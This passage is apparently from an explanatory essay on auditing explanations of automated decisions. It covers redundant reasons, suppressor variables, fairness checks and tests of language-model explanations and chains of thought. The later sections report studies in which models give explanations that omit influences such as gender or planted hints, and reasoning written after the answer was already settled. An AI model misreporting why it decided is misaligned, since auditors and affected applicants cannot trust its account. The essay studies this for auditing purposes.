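Public administration has many rules with several separate reasons, each sufficient for the same decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the US. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Either fact bars admission under the federal rules. Given the rules and the application, the language model Gemma-4-12B wrote that the family was ineligible because its assets exceeded the limit. This is true, and the model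 cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be denied again because of the home.

An auditor who altered the assets would see no change in the output. Here the rules are written down, so anyone can confirm that the asset rule applied and that the explanation named a real reason. The auditor would therefore be wrong to conclude from the unchanged output that the explanation was false.

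To find out how often this happens, Arunkumar turned seven real rule systems into small programs. Four control access to software and computing resources, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. The programs have few enough inputs that Arunkumar could work through every possible case and compute all the sufficient reasons for each denial. In six of the seven systems, no single correct reason was enough to reverse the decision in 95% to 100% of the denials that had two or more reasons.

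The seventh system, a set of permissions modelled on GitHub, served as a control. All its reasons involve the requester's role, so altering any one of them can reverse the decision. The share was 0.00, as the hitting-set result predicts, but only 16 of the system's 336 denials had more than one reason.

In these figures, the person's request is held fixed, and that restriction can itself create the problem. One of the access systems blocks certain new software deployments but never blocks updates. If a requester could relabel a deployment as an update, altering any one reason would reverse the denial. A requester who wants a new deployment can't do that, and with this input fixed, altering a single reason never reverses the denial. The alterations an auditor permits therefore affect whether a correct explanation gets a null result.

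Arunkumar then scored 141,750 explanations of such denials from 20 language models, mainly on whether some change to the inputs an explanation cited could reverse the decision. For 11 small open models, citing a true reason predicted well whether such a change existed when a denial had only one reason (0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but no better than chance when it had several (0.49). In 37% of 17,859 explanations that completely covered at least one reason, the requester could not reverse the denial by changing the cited inputs.

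Explanations succeeded more often when they covered more of the reasons. Adding one sentence that asked for every rule that caused the denial raised the success rate of each of the 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The strongest commercial models already succeeded in 92% to 99% of denials with several reasons, though their average fell to 84% when there were four or more reasons.

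The study separates whether the family's explanation is true from whether it helps them get a home. Their explanation is true but doesn't help. A null result is good evidence that it doesn't help, which an agency should care about, but poor evidence about whether it is true.

The shares don't apply directly to scoring models. Under eligibility rules, any one disqualifying condition is often enough to reject an applicant, whereas in a score the conditions usually add up. Arunkumar also counted every possible combination of inputs once, however rare it is among real applicants. The figures therefore show how badly the inference can fail but don't measure how often it fails at a typical bank.

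### Follow-up tests

If the output doesn't change when an input is changed, further tests can show whether a second input was sustaining it. Suppose the woman is denied under the three-input rules, and an explanation names her late payments. The table shows what an auditor would find without seeing the rules.

| Test | Credit use | Late payments | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 80% | 3 | $50,000 | Denied |
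| Late payments reset | 80% | 0 | $50,000 | Denied |
| Credit use reset | 30% | 3 | $50,000 | Denied |
| Both reset | 30% | 0 | $50,000 | Approved |
| Only late payments kept | 30% | 3 | $60,000 | Approved |

**Joint alteration.** The auditor should begin by altering the highlighted input together with others. Resetting credit use and late payments together reverses the denial, though resetting either alone does not. This proves that the model depends on late payments, because the application with only credit use reset and the one with both inputs reset differ only in late payments and get different decisions. The auditor needs the single resets as well as the joint one, because if resetting credit use alone had reversed the denial, the joint result would not be evidence about late payments.

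The number of runs grows quickly with the size of the group. Twenty inputs make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. An auditor interested in one highlighted input needs only the 19 pairs and 171 triples that contain it. With five replacement values for each input, those pairs take 475 runs and the triples take 21,375. That takes little compute for a scoring formula but a lot for a language model that also needs repeat runs. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, in which the tester builds a group one input at a time. This search can stall when inputs are redundant, because changing the first one alone may have no visible effect.

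The auditor next keeps the highlighted input and resets all the others. If the output stays the same, but would have changed had every input been reset, then the highlighted input makes a difference when the others are at their reset values. This test takes one or two runs and works no matter how many other inputs could produce the same output. For example, if five conditions each guaranteed a denial, resetting them in pairs would leave the denial unchanged and not reveal that any of them mattered, but keeping any one and resetting the rest would still produce a denial.

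The keep-only test misses inputs that affect the decision only in combination. Keeping only the woman's late payments gets her approved, because the rule requires both late payments and a low income for denial. Her late payments are part of a sufficient reason for denial, but both the single-removal test and the keep-only test miss them.

The two tests often rank inputs differently. In another of Pawar and colleagues' tasks, models matched clients with financial advisors and named the three client details that mattered most. The researchers ranked those details twice, once by how often changing a detail changed the choice of advisor and once by how often keeping only that detail preserved the choice. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

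Inputs left out of a successful keep-only test may still matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which two internal parts, A and B, copy the same yes-or-no input, and the output is "yes" if either part is on. Keeping only A reproduces the output, and so does keeping only B. The two explanations are the same size, so preferring the smallest one doesn't decide between them. Switching A on while the input is "no" changes the output to "yes", which an explanation that mentions only B can't account for. If no such test has been run, the paper recommends reporting that either part is enough.

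An auditor can similarly insert a value into a credit record instead of removing one, for example by raising an approved applicant's credit use to 80%. Mueller also recommends combining insertion with removal, because insertion can reveal a cause that a substitute would otherwise hide.

An auditor who knows the data can skip much of the search by altering suspected substitutes first. In the bank's tree model, late payments and overdue accounts were near-duplicates that triggered the same penalty. An auditor who suspects this can clear the overdue accounts first, which leaves the score unchanged, and then reset the late payments, which lowers it. In the reverse order, the overdue accounts would appear responsible for the whole drop. The auditor should therefore alter the highlighted input last.

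The auditor should also try more than one sequence. In the three-input example, resetting income and then credit use gets the woman approved before the auditor changes her late payments. Resetting credit use first leaves the denial in place, and resetting late payments next gets her approved. Each substitute the auditor alters also takes the record further from the real applicant, so a long sequence risks producing an off-distribution input.

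**Searching for sufficient reasons.** An auditor with access to the model's formula can use proof instead of sampling. One simple procedure is to hold every input at the applicant's value, then release the inputs one at a time. An input stays released if the decision is certain to stay the same whatever values the released inputs take; otherwise, the auditor holds it again. The inputs still held at the end form a sufficient reason. The order of release can change which reason the auditor finds. In the woman's case, releasing credit use first gives late payments and income as the sufficient reason, while releasing late payments first gives credit use.

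Each step needs a program that can prove a guarantee over all possible values. An auditor with only query access can disprove a guarantee by finding one exception, but can't confirm it unless there are few enough combinations to try them all.

One run of this procedure finds one sufficient reason, and the highlighted input may belong to a different one. Listing all the contrastive explanations can be easier than listing all the sufficient reasons. For a single decision tree with yes-or-no inputs, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a method that lists every contrastive explanation in time polynomial in the size of the tree, and no such guarantee exists for sufficient reasons. By the duality, an input that appears in no contrastive explanation is also in no sufficient reason.

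Sufficient reasons are harder to find for neural networks. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, though modern solvers are often fast enough in practice. Its method also finds contrastive examples first, then derives the sufficient reasons from them.

A validator inside the bank may be able to inspect the model and establish that it ignores the highlighted input, because the input has zero weight or no tree splits on it. The validator can also check a log to see which rule ended the process, and so distinguish preemption from overdetermination. Inspection is less decisive for a large neural network, because when one internal component is disabled, another pathway may compensate and leave the output unchanged. As with the inputs, an unchanged output does not show that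 the component was unused.

### When a null result counts against an explanation

How strongly an unchanged output counts against an explanation depends on how often a correct explanation would produce one. Under Arunkumar's food-assistance rules, about 70% of the possible denials have two or more reasons, and in those denials, altering one correct reason leaves the denial in place 96% of the time. By a rough calculation, a correct explanation that names one reason would therefore produce an unchanged output in about 67% of possible denials, even if the auditor tried every value of the cited inputs. An explanation that names an irrelevant input would always produce one.

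Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the explanation is correct. If a correct explanation produces a null result 67% of the time and a wrong one always does, a null result raises the chance that the explanation is wrong from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 60%. If redundancy were rare, and a correct explanation produced a null result only 5% of the time, the chance would rise to about 95%.

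An unchanged output is the strongest evidence against an explanation when the explanation implies that the stated factor was necessary for the decision. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her with credit use of 30%. If the application is still denied after that change, the statement is false, even if a second reason was enough for a denial, because the bank said the outcome would have been different.

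Rejecting a looser claim, such as "credit use contributed to the denial", takes more evidence. The auditor needs suitable replacement values and a confidence interval that excludes the smallest effect that matters. The auditor also needs to search for inputs that can substitute for the highlighted one, both by keeping only the highlighted input and by altering it together with the most likely substitutes. If the model is known to add up separate terms, a null result on the score makes this search unnecessary.

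In the table below, A is the highlighted input and B is a possible substitute. The conclusions assume that identical runs give the same output, or that the changes clearly exceed the variation between identical runs.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Altering A changes nothing, with no further tests | A was not necessary for this output with this replacement value |
| Altering A leaves the decision unchanged but moves the score | The model depends on A, but this change in A was not enough to reverse the decision |
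| Altering A or B alone changes nothing, but altering both does | The model depends on both, and each can cover for the other |
| Altering A changes nothing, but keeping only A preserves an output that a full reset would change | A is enough for the output against that reference profile, and other inputs are also enough without it |
| Altering B changes the output, and altering A has no effect before or after that | B matters here, and there is some evidence against A, though a third input may be covering for it |
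| A has no effect across realistic values, when kept alone, or after altering likely substitutes, and a positive control worked | A probably played no part in this decision, though it may matter for other applicants |
| Altering A changes nothing, but the log shows that A's rule ended the process | The explanation is right about the process, and another rule would have produced the same decision |
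| A has zero weight or appears in no split | The model does not use A for any applicant |

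## What a changed output shows

If an auditor resets only credit use and the bank's model gives a different score, the model depends on credit use. But an explanation that passes this test may still omit the main reason, rank the reasons in the wrong order, or mislead a reader about what predicts default.

Suppose the bank applies its first formula to a man who uses 60% of his credit, has one late payment and earns $50,000. He scores 46, above the cutoff of 45, so the bank denies him. An average applicant scores 26.

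| Input reset to its average | Fall in score | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 15 | 31 | Approved |
| Late payments | 3 | 43 | Approved |
| Income | 2 | 44 | Approved |

An explanation that names only the applicant's income passes a check that counts decision flips. Yet income accounts for only 2 of the 20 points separating him from the average applicant, while credit use accounts for 15. The check could not reveal that credit use was missing from the explanation because it never changed credit use. Keeping his income and resetting everything else would have revealed the omission, because his score would have dropped to 28.

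An explanation can also pass because it lists too much. If it lists credit use and nine fields with zero weight, resetting all ten lowers the score by the same 15 points as resetting credit use alone. Zhou and colleagues note that an explanation can capture every important input by selecting all inputs, so they also measure precision, the share of highlighted inputs that matter. Here it is one in ten. They could calculate precision because they had planted the important inputs. An auditor can approximate it by resetting all but one of the highlighted inputs, leaving out a different one each time, and checking whether the output changes less, although redundant inputs will also look unnecessary in this test.

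Altering the highlighted inputs together doesn't show how they rank in importance. In Shanklin and colleagues' four-input example, the explanation that scored best on comprehensiveness highlighted the two inputs with the smallest individual effects.

### Outputs that almost any alteration would change

Because the man was one point above the cutoff, almost any favourable change would have got him approved. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured a similar effect in eight typed decision models that judged pairs of responses. Each additional 0.1 of margin behind the original verdict roughly halved the odds of a flip. A flip in a borderline case is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation.

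Some language models change their answers after edits that should make no difference. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked each model to list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed each concept from the question and asked again, which changed the answer 23.3% of the time. In a separate test, about 22.5% of the answers changed when they had GPT-4o-mini reword the questions without altering the clinical details.

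| Model | Answers changed by removing a cited concept | Answers changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For the last three models, a changed answer is little evidence that the cited concept mattered, because harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often. This comparison is rough, since rewording affects the whole question and may have altered more than the phrasing. The answers also varied without any edit. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times, the share of runs that agreed averaged between 73% and 96%, depending on the model.

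Cited concepts passed the removal test more often when the model's answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%), and less often when repeated runs agreed. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach some correct answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. Instability is a simpler explanation. If a model's answer varies between runs, any edit may change it, and the removed concept will appear to have mattered. Unless auditors compare the result with a matched random baseline or a harmless rewording, the check favours explanations of the least reliable answers.

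### Suppressor variables

In a model that predicts default, even a response clearly larger than the baseline does not show that the altered input carries information about who defaults. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a prediction can depend on an input that carries no such information. An explanation method has what they call the statistical association property if every input it marks as significantly important is statistically associated with the outcome the model is meant to predict. Shapley values, LIME and many other popular methods lack this property.

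Changing an input can change a model's output even if that input is unrelated to the outcome the model predicts. Such an input, called a suppressor variable, helps the model by removing irrelevant variation from another input. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may still use age to judge whether a reading is high.

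The simplest example in Haufe and colleagues' paper has an outcome Y and an independent quantity X2. The other input is

X1 = Y − X2

X1 could be the reading from an instrument that is supposed to measure Y but reads too low by X2. If Y is 1 and X2 is 0.5, the instrument reads 0.5. A model that adds X1 and X2 recovers Y exactly, although X2 alone carries no information about Y.

| Case | Y | X2 | X1 | Output (X1 + X2) |
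|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| X2 changed in the record only | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| X2 changed in the world | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

An explanation-sensitivity check usually changes only the record. Changing the recorded X2 to −0.5 lowers the output from 1 to 0, which correctly supports the claim that the model responds to X2. But if X2 had really been −0.5, the instrument reading would have changed too, and the output would have stayed at 1. Haufe and colleagues add that removing X2 makes the model less accurate, so the usual faithfulness tests give higher scores to explanations that highlight X2.

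*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Each gram of carbohydrate raises the reading by 0.4 points, and diabetes raises it by 40. Without either, readings average 85, with random variation of about 10 points, and 15% of patients have diabetes. After a breakfast of 60 grams, a reading of 140 implies a 93% probability of diabetes. If an auditor changes the breakfast in the record to 100 grams but leaves the reading at 140, the probability drops to 2%, because food now explains most of the high reading. If the patient had really eaten 100 grams, the reading would have been 156 and the probability would still be 93%. Some healthy people do have a reading of 140 after a breakfast that size, so the drop isn't an artefact of an off-distribution input.

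A suppressor can even rank first. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, X1 is the outcome plus noise, and X2 is only noise. In the best linear model, the weight on X2 divided by the weight on X1 is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If c is 0.9 and s₁ is twice s₂, the ratio is −1.8. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) warns that weights like these could lead a reader to think the suppressor is about twice as important as the informative input.

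The property also has a weakness. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes two independent coin flips and an outcome that is 1 only when the coins differ. Neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. A method that required each input to have its own association would dismiss both, and Martin and Haufe accept that such a requirement is too narrow. Suppressors show the same pattern, because they too are informative only once another input is known. An auditor needs causal knowledge to tell the two cases apart, such as knowing that breakfast affects glucose but does not cause diabetes. It is also unclear how common the problem is, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that its practical effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

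### Altering a record and altering the world

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a person's true characteristics from the inputs to the algorithm. The two normally match, but they differ once an auditor edits one field.

An edit can have a smaller effect than a real change, as with the woman's income in the bank's tree model, or a larger one, as with the patient's breakfast. An auditor therefore cannot use the effect of an edit as an upper or lower limit on the effect of a real change.

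### Sensitivity to a protected attribute

The difference matters most when the altered input is a protected attribute, such as race or sex. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that predicts accidents from car colour. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than others, so an insurer that uses only colour overcharges them. Adding race to a linear model corrects this. The prediction is then counterfactually fair, meaning it would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group and every input affected by group membership had changed accordingly.

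*An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) puts numbers on a similar case, with engine power in place of colour and gender in place of race:

engine power = 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness

accident risk = 20 × aggressiveness

The insurer can't observe aggressiveness, but it can work out the risk from the other two quantities:

predicted risk = 2.5 × engine power − 7.5 × gender

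In a model that uses both gender and engine power, changing gender from 0 to 1 in the record lowers the predicted risk by 7.5. A real change in gender would also raise engine power by 3, which adds the 7.5 back, so the model is counterfactually fair. A model that uses only engine power has no gender field to alter, but a real change in gender would raise its prediction. A check that alters only the gender field would therefore flag the fair model and miss the unfair one.

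This conclusion depends on the causal equations. If gender really added 2 to engine power, the right correction would be 5, and subtracting 7.5 would give one group an unearned discount.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a real correction in data on 77,836 adults. A reported family history of colorectal cancer raised the odds of developing it within ten years by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants. Zink and colleagues attribute this gap largely to less reliable reporting of family history for Black participants. Adding race to the risk model increased the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

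In that model, changing "white" to "Black" in the record raises the odds of cancer by 38% for someone with no known family history, but lowers them by about 22% for someone with one. Altering one record would show only one of these effects. Race is not a pure suppressor, because Black participants had a slightly higher cancer rate (1.5% against 1.3%).

An adjustment described as a correction may still be inaccurate or have unfair consequences. A formula for estimating kidney function formerly raised the result for Black patients by about 16% to offset their higher average level of creatinine, the substance used in the calculation. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that this made their kidneys appear healthier and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants.

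An auditor who wants to know the effect of race in the world must also decide which other traits change with it. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. The effect was indistinguishable from zero when the candidates' other traits were held equal, but positive when traits associated with race varied with it. Leavitt treats both as genuine causal effects that answer different questions.

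### When the model's function is enough

An auditor can reply that none of this matters if the task is to describe the model. Janzing and colleagues argue that because an algorithm's inputs cause its output, measuring its response requires no knowledge of how the characteristics affect one another outside the computer.

The reply is right about the question it addresses. Haufe and colleagues write that high importance on a protected attribute need not mean that the attribute is "used" for prediction. But the model that adds X1 and X2 does use X2, although the purpose X2 serves remains open. An explanation with the statistical association property would have to omit X2, and an auditor who then altered X2 would see the output change. No explanation of that model can therefore both have the property and list every input to which the model responds.

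Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between two kinds of Shapley values, one that ignores correlations between inputs and one that respects them, depends on the application. They ranked the inputs to a loan model with each kind, then reset each applicant's top-ranked inputs to their averages. Predicted risk of default fell faster with the rankings that ignored correlations. In a simulated search for the 40 genes out of 1,000 that affected a drug response, the version that respects correlations found more of them. The loan test's design partly favors the version that ignores correlations, because the test edits one field at a time, as that version assumes. The test also measures predicted default, so it does not show that the same changes would make anyone more likely to repay.

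Raskutti and colleagues similarly match different definitions of fairness to different kinds of irrelevance. The table extends this approach to questions an auditor might ask about a loan model.

| Audit question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Did this decision depend on the field, and does the explanation describe that dependence correctly? | Model runs on altered records |
| Would the bank have approved the same record with a different value in the field? | Model runs on altered records |
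| Does the field carry information about default? | Data on who defaulted |
| Do approval rates differ between groups? | Decisions and group membership for many applicants |
| Do error rates differ between groups? | The same data, plus who defaulted |
| Would the decision have differed if the applicant had belonged to another group? | Model runs, plus a causal account of what else would have changed |
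| Would changing the characteristic make the applicant less likely to default? | Evidence about causes of default, which model runs cannot supply |

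## Checking written reasons from language models

When a language model gives its reasons in prose, an auditor can alter either the facts that the explanation cites or the reasoning text itself. If a model rejects a job applicant for lack of experience, the auditor can add five years of experience to the application and ask again. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The auditor can cut, replace or rewrite parts of that text and have the model answer from the altered version.

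These tests can give conflicting results. Suppose the model would have rejected the applicant for lack of experience even if it had written no reasoning. Then adding experience to the application changes the answer, but deleting the reasoning does not.

### Unsound and incomplete explanations

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation unsound if it cites factors that did not influence the answer, and incomplete if it omits factors that did. Altering the cited facts can only reveal unsoundness. To find an omission, the auditor has to alter facts the explanation does not mention.

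In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of an omission. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was 54, intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was 26, liked helping people and was good at solving problems. They asked the question 100 times with A as a man and B as a woman, then swapped the genders and changed nothing else.

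| | A is a man, B is a woman | A is a woman, B is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Model prefers A | 26% | 70% |
| Model prefers B | 74% | 30% |
| Explanation cites traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanation cites age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanation cites gender | 0% | 0% |

The model preferred the woman both before and after the swap, so the explanations were incomplete. The swap doesn't show whether they were also unsound, because it left age and skills unchanged. The model chose the woman 74% of the time when she had B's profile and 70% when she had A's, a difference well within sampling error. Age, skills and order of presentation therefore had little combined effect, but they may have cancelled one another out.

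### The inserted-word test

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) look for omissions by adding words to the input until the answer changes, then checking whether the new explanation mentions those words. In one example, a model had to judge whether a description of a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra supports the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When they changed the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color.

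If adding a word doesn't change the answer, the test can't show whether the explanation is faithful, because the word may have had no influence and the explanation would then be right to omit it. The overall failure rate still includes these cases in its denominator, so it depends on how well the search finds words that change the answer. For one model, random adjectives and adverbs changed 35% of the answers, and the explanation omitted the word in 58% of those cases, or 20% of all cases. Words added by a trained editing model changed 60% of the answers. The explanation omitted them in only 46% of those cases, but that was 27% of all cases, so the overall failure rate rose even though the explanations omitted influential words less often.

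Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and call the test incomplete. They also suggest that finding few omissions could be evidence of faithfulness, but that would require showing that the search finds influential words when they exist.

The test can go wrong in other ways. An added word may shift the model's focus to another part of the input, which then determines the answer. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is rare but did not test it. Their program also searches the explanation for the exact added word, so it would miss a paraphrase. They found no paraphrases when they read 100 cases per model, but those were small models trained on short explanations. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses string matching, which would fail an explanation that called the blue suit "navy". An explanation that repeated the whole input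 would always pass.

Atanasova and colleagues also tested sufficiency by building a new input from the reasons in the explanation. In one task, the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense. When they replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation, the answer changed in 23% to 40% of cases, depending on the model.

### Altering whole concepts

Explanations usually refer to concepts, such as a candidate's age, that may span several words. Matton and colleagues therefore use a second language model to list the concepts in a question, propose other plausible values for each and rewrite the question with one concept changed. They also make versions that remove the information, so that a reader can't tell the candidates' ages at all. They put each version to the model several times and compare the distributions of answers:

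concept effect = average over the alternative values of KL( answers after the edit ‖ answers before )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. If the gender swap is the only alternative value, the effect of gender in the nurse example is

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42

They compare this with the share of explanations that cite the concept, which is zero for gender. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these two quantities across its concepts.

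A correlation score can be high even when explanations often cite irrelevant concepts. If explanations cited a decisive concept 70% of the time and each of two irrelevant ones 60% of the time, the score would be 1. An auditor should therefore report each concept's effect and citation rate as well as the score.

Because repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, Matton and colleagues estimate the effects with one statistical model for the whole dataset. It assumes that concepts in the same category, such as demographics, have effects of similar size. This makes the estimates more stable but pulls each one towards the average for its category. For a single disputed decision, the auditor should therefore report the raw counts too. On questions designed to elicit social bias, the method showed that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out the influence of both social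 bias and safety measures.

Researchers can count omissions more easily when they plant the influence themselves. Luo and colleagues added hints such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options" to factual questions. They measured how often the explanation mentioned the hint in cases where the hint had switched the answer to the hinted option. On a scale from 0 to 1, corrected for chance switches, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.225 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.120. When the researchers told the models to ignore the user's opinion, the scores fell to 0.019 and 0.

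Their remedy is to remove every uncited fact from the question and ask again in a fresh context. If a helper model identifies the uncited facts correctly and the new explanation cites the same facts as the old one, no uncited fact can influence the new answer. On the hinted questions, the correlation between effects and citations rose from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma. The remedy can change the decision because it aligns the answer with the explanation.

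An auditor can run a keep-only test, which removes the facts the explanation doesn't cite and keeps the ones it does. If this changes the model's answer more often than harmless rewording does, the explanation probably left out something that mattered. The test can't reveal unsound reasons, because the cited facts stay in the question.

### Counterfactual experiments on unexpected behaviour

These tests start from prepared questions or planted cues. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues extended the approach to behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. An investigating model flagged an unexpected behaviour, then ran 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour recurred. A separate judge scored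 how well the experiments supported the resulting explanation.

In 26 of 30 descriptions of a function called randomNum, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers the function returns. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The original names suggest a different range from the one the function's arithmetic produces.

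Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured outcomes as ground truth, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moves the rate by at most 15. The gap between these thresholds excludes most borderline cases, but 30 responses is a small sample for concluding that an edit does not change the behaviour. When the rate is near 50%, the standard error of a difference between two sets of 30 is about 13 points, so an observed shift of 15 points is compatible with a true shift of 30 or more.

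They then used these outcomes to test three tools that read a model's internal activations. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, used a transcript and a proposed edit to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Giving it any of the tools did not improve its predictions. The tools' output often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The output of one tool, which describes activations in words, included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

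An auditor with query access could test the edit on the model instead of predicting its result. A complete investigation cost $1 to $2, so expense is a weak reason to rely on the model's own account.

### Altering the reasoning text

Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input for producing it. An auditor who can give the model an edited chain can therefore test whether the answer depends on the chain.

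Different edits to a model's written reasoning test different claims about it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested 50 correct answers for each combination of five small models and four yes-or-no tasks. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. When they replaced it with reasoning containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half of the answers changed for every model on a task about spotting anachronisms, although reasoning helped accuracy less on that task than on the others.

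The ellipsis results show that the model can reach the same answer without the reasoning. Cox and colleagues go further and conclude that the answer usually doesn't depend on the reasoning. But wrong reasoning did change the anachronism answers, so those answers depended on the text in at least one sense.

There is better evidence that the models often settle on an answer early. A simple classifier could usually predict the final answer from the model's activations before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction the classifier had found also changed answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions. Prediction was weakest on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most.

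### Truncation and filler

A changed answer is also ambiguous. It may mean that the model depended on the missing reasoning, or that cutting the reasoning short disturbed the model regardless of what the missing text said. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a model that decides whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Cutting its reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, which could reflect either effect. Replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%.

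Without any reasoning, this model chose to speak at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Nearly all the changes in the experiment were towards speaking, so much of the effect came from the model returning to that default. The 12.6-point gap between the two conditions is more useful because it measures what the first half of the reasoning contributed. Mendi and Bent call this contribution modest but statistically reliable. The gap doesn't show what the second half contributed. To measure that, the auditor could keep the first half and compare the original second half with filler of the same length.

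The gap also varied between training runs. Mendi and Bent trained the model three times with the same reward for correct decisions, and the gap was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. A result for one version of a model may therefore not hold after retraining.

They found that probabilities were no help, because the decision had a probability near 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted.

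### Why single steps rarely matter

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) altered single steps in the reasoning chains of five models working on mathematics problems. They deleted steps, replaced them with filler such as "Let me think...", paraphrased them or averaged their internal activations over other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, altering one step had no meaningful effect on whether the model reached the right answer, which they attribute to redundancy among the steps.

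The chains themselves were necessary. Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that the model got wrong at least four times out of five when answering without reasoning.

Removing steps jointly worked better. They took the shortest opening stretch of each chain that was enough for the model to answer correctly, then deleted steps from it for as long as the model still could. The best method for choosing which steps to delete left 18% to 31% of the stretch on average. When a language model read the text and ranked the steps by importance, more of the stretch remained than when they deleted steps in random order, although the random procedure tried more deletions. An auditor's impression of which steps are important may be no more reliable than the language model's ranking.

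Before the search, Nikankin and colleagues removed any step that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it. Otherwise the model could copy the answer, and the rest of the chain would look unnecessary. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters by cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems at different points and forcing the model to answer.

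| Share of reasoning kept | Accuracy | Problems where the kept part already states the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

Accuracy rose at almost the same rate as the share of chains that had already stated the answer. If the model gives the same answer after its chain is truncated, the auditor should check whether the remaining text contains that answer.

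### When an answer must rest on its chain

He and colleagues also prove when a model cannot do without its reasoning. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps each time it produces a word. It gets more steps by writing intermediate results and taking them as input for the next word. The "ceiling" of a task is the best accuracy that any computation of such fixed depth can reach on it. Suppose someone replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on what the chain said, such as filler or a restatement of the question. The theorem says that accuracy then can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained:

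accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the chain − ceiling

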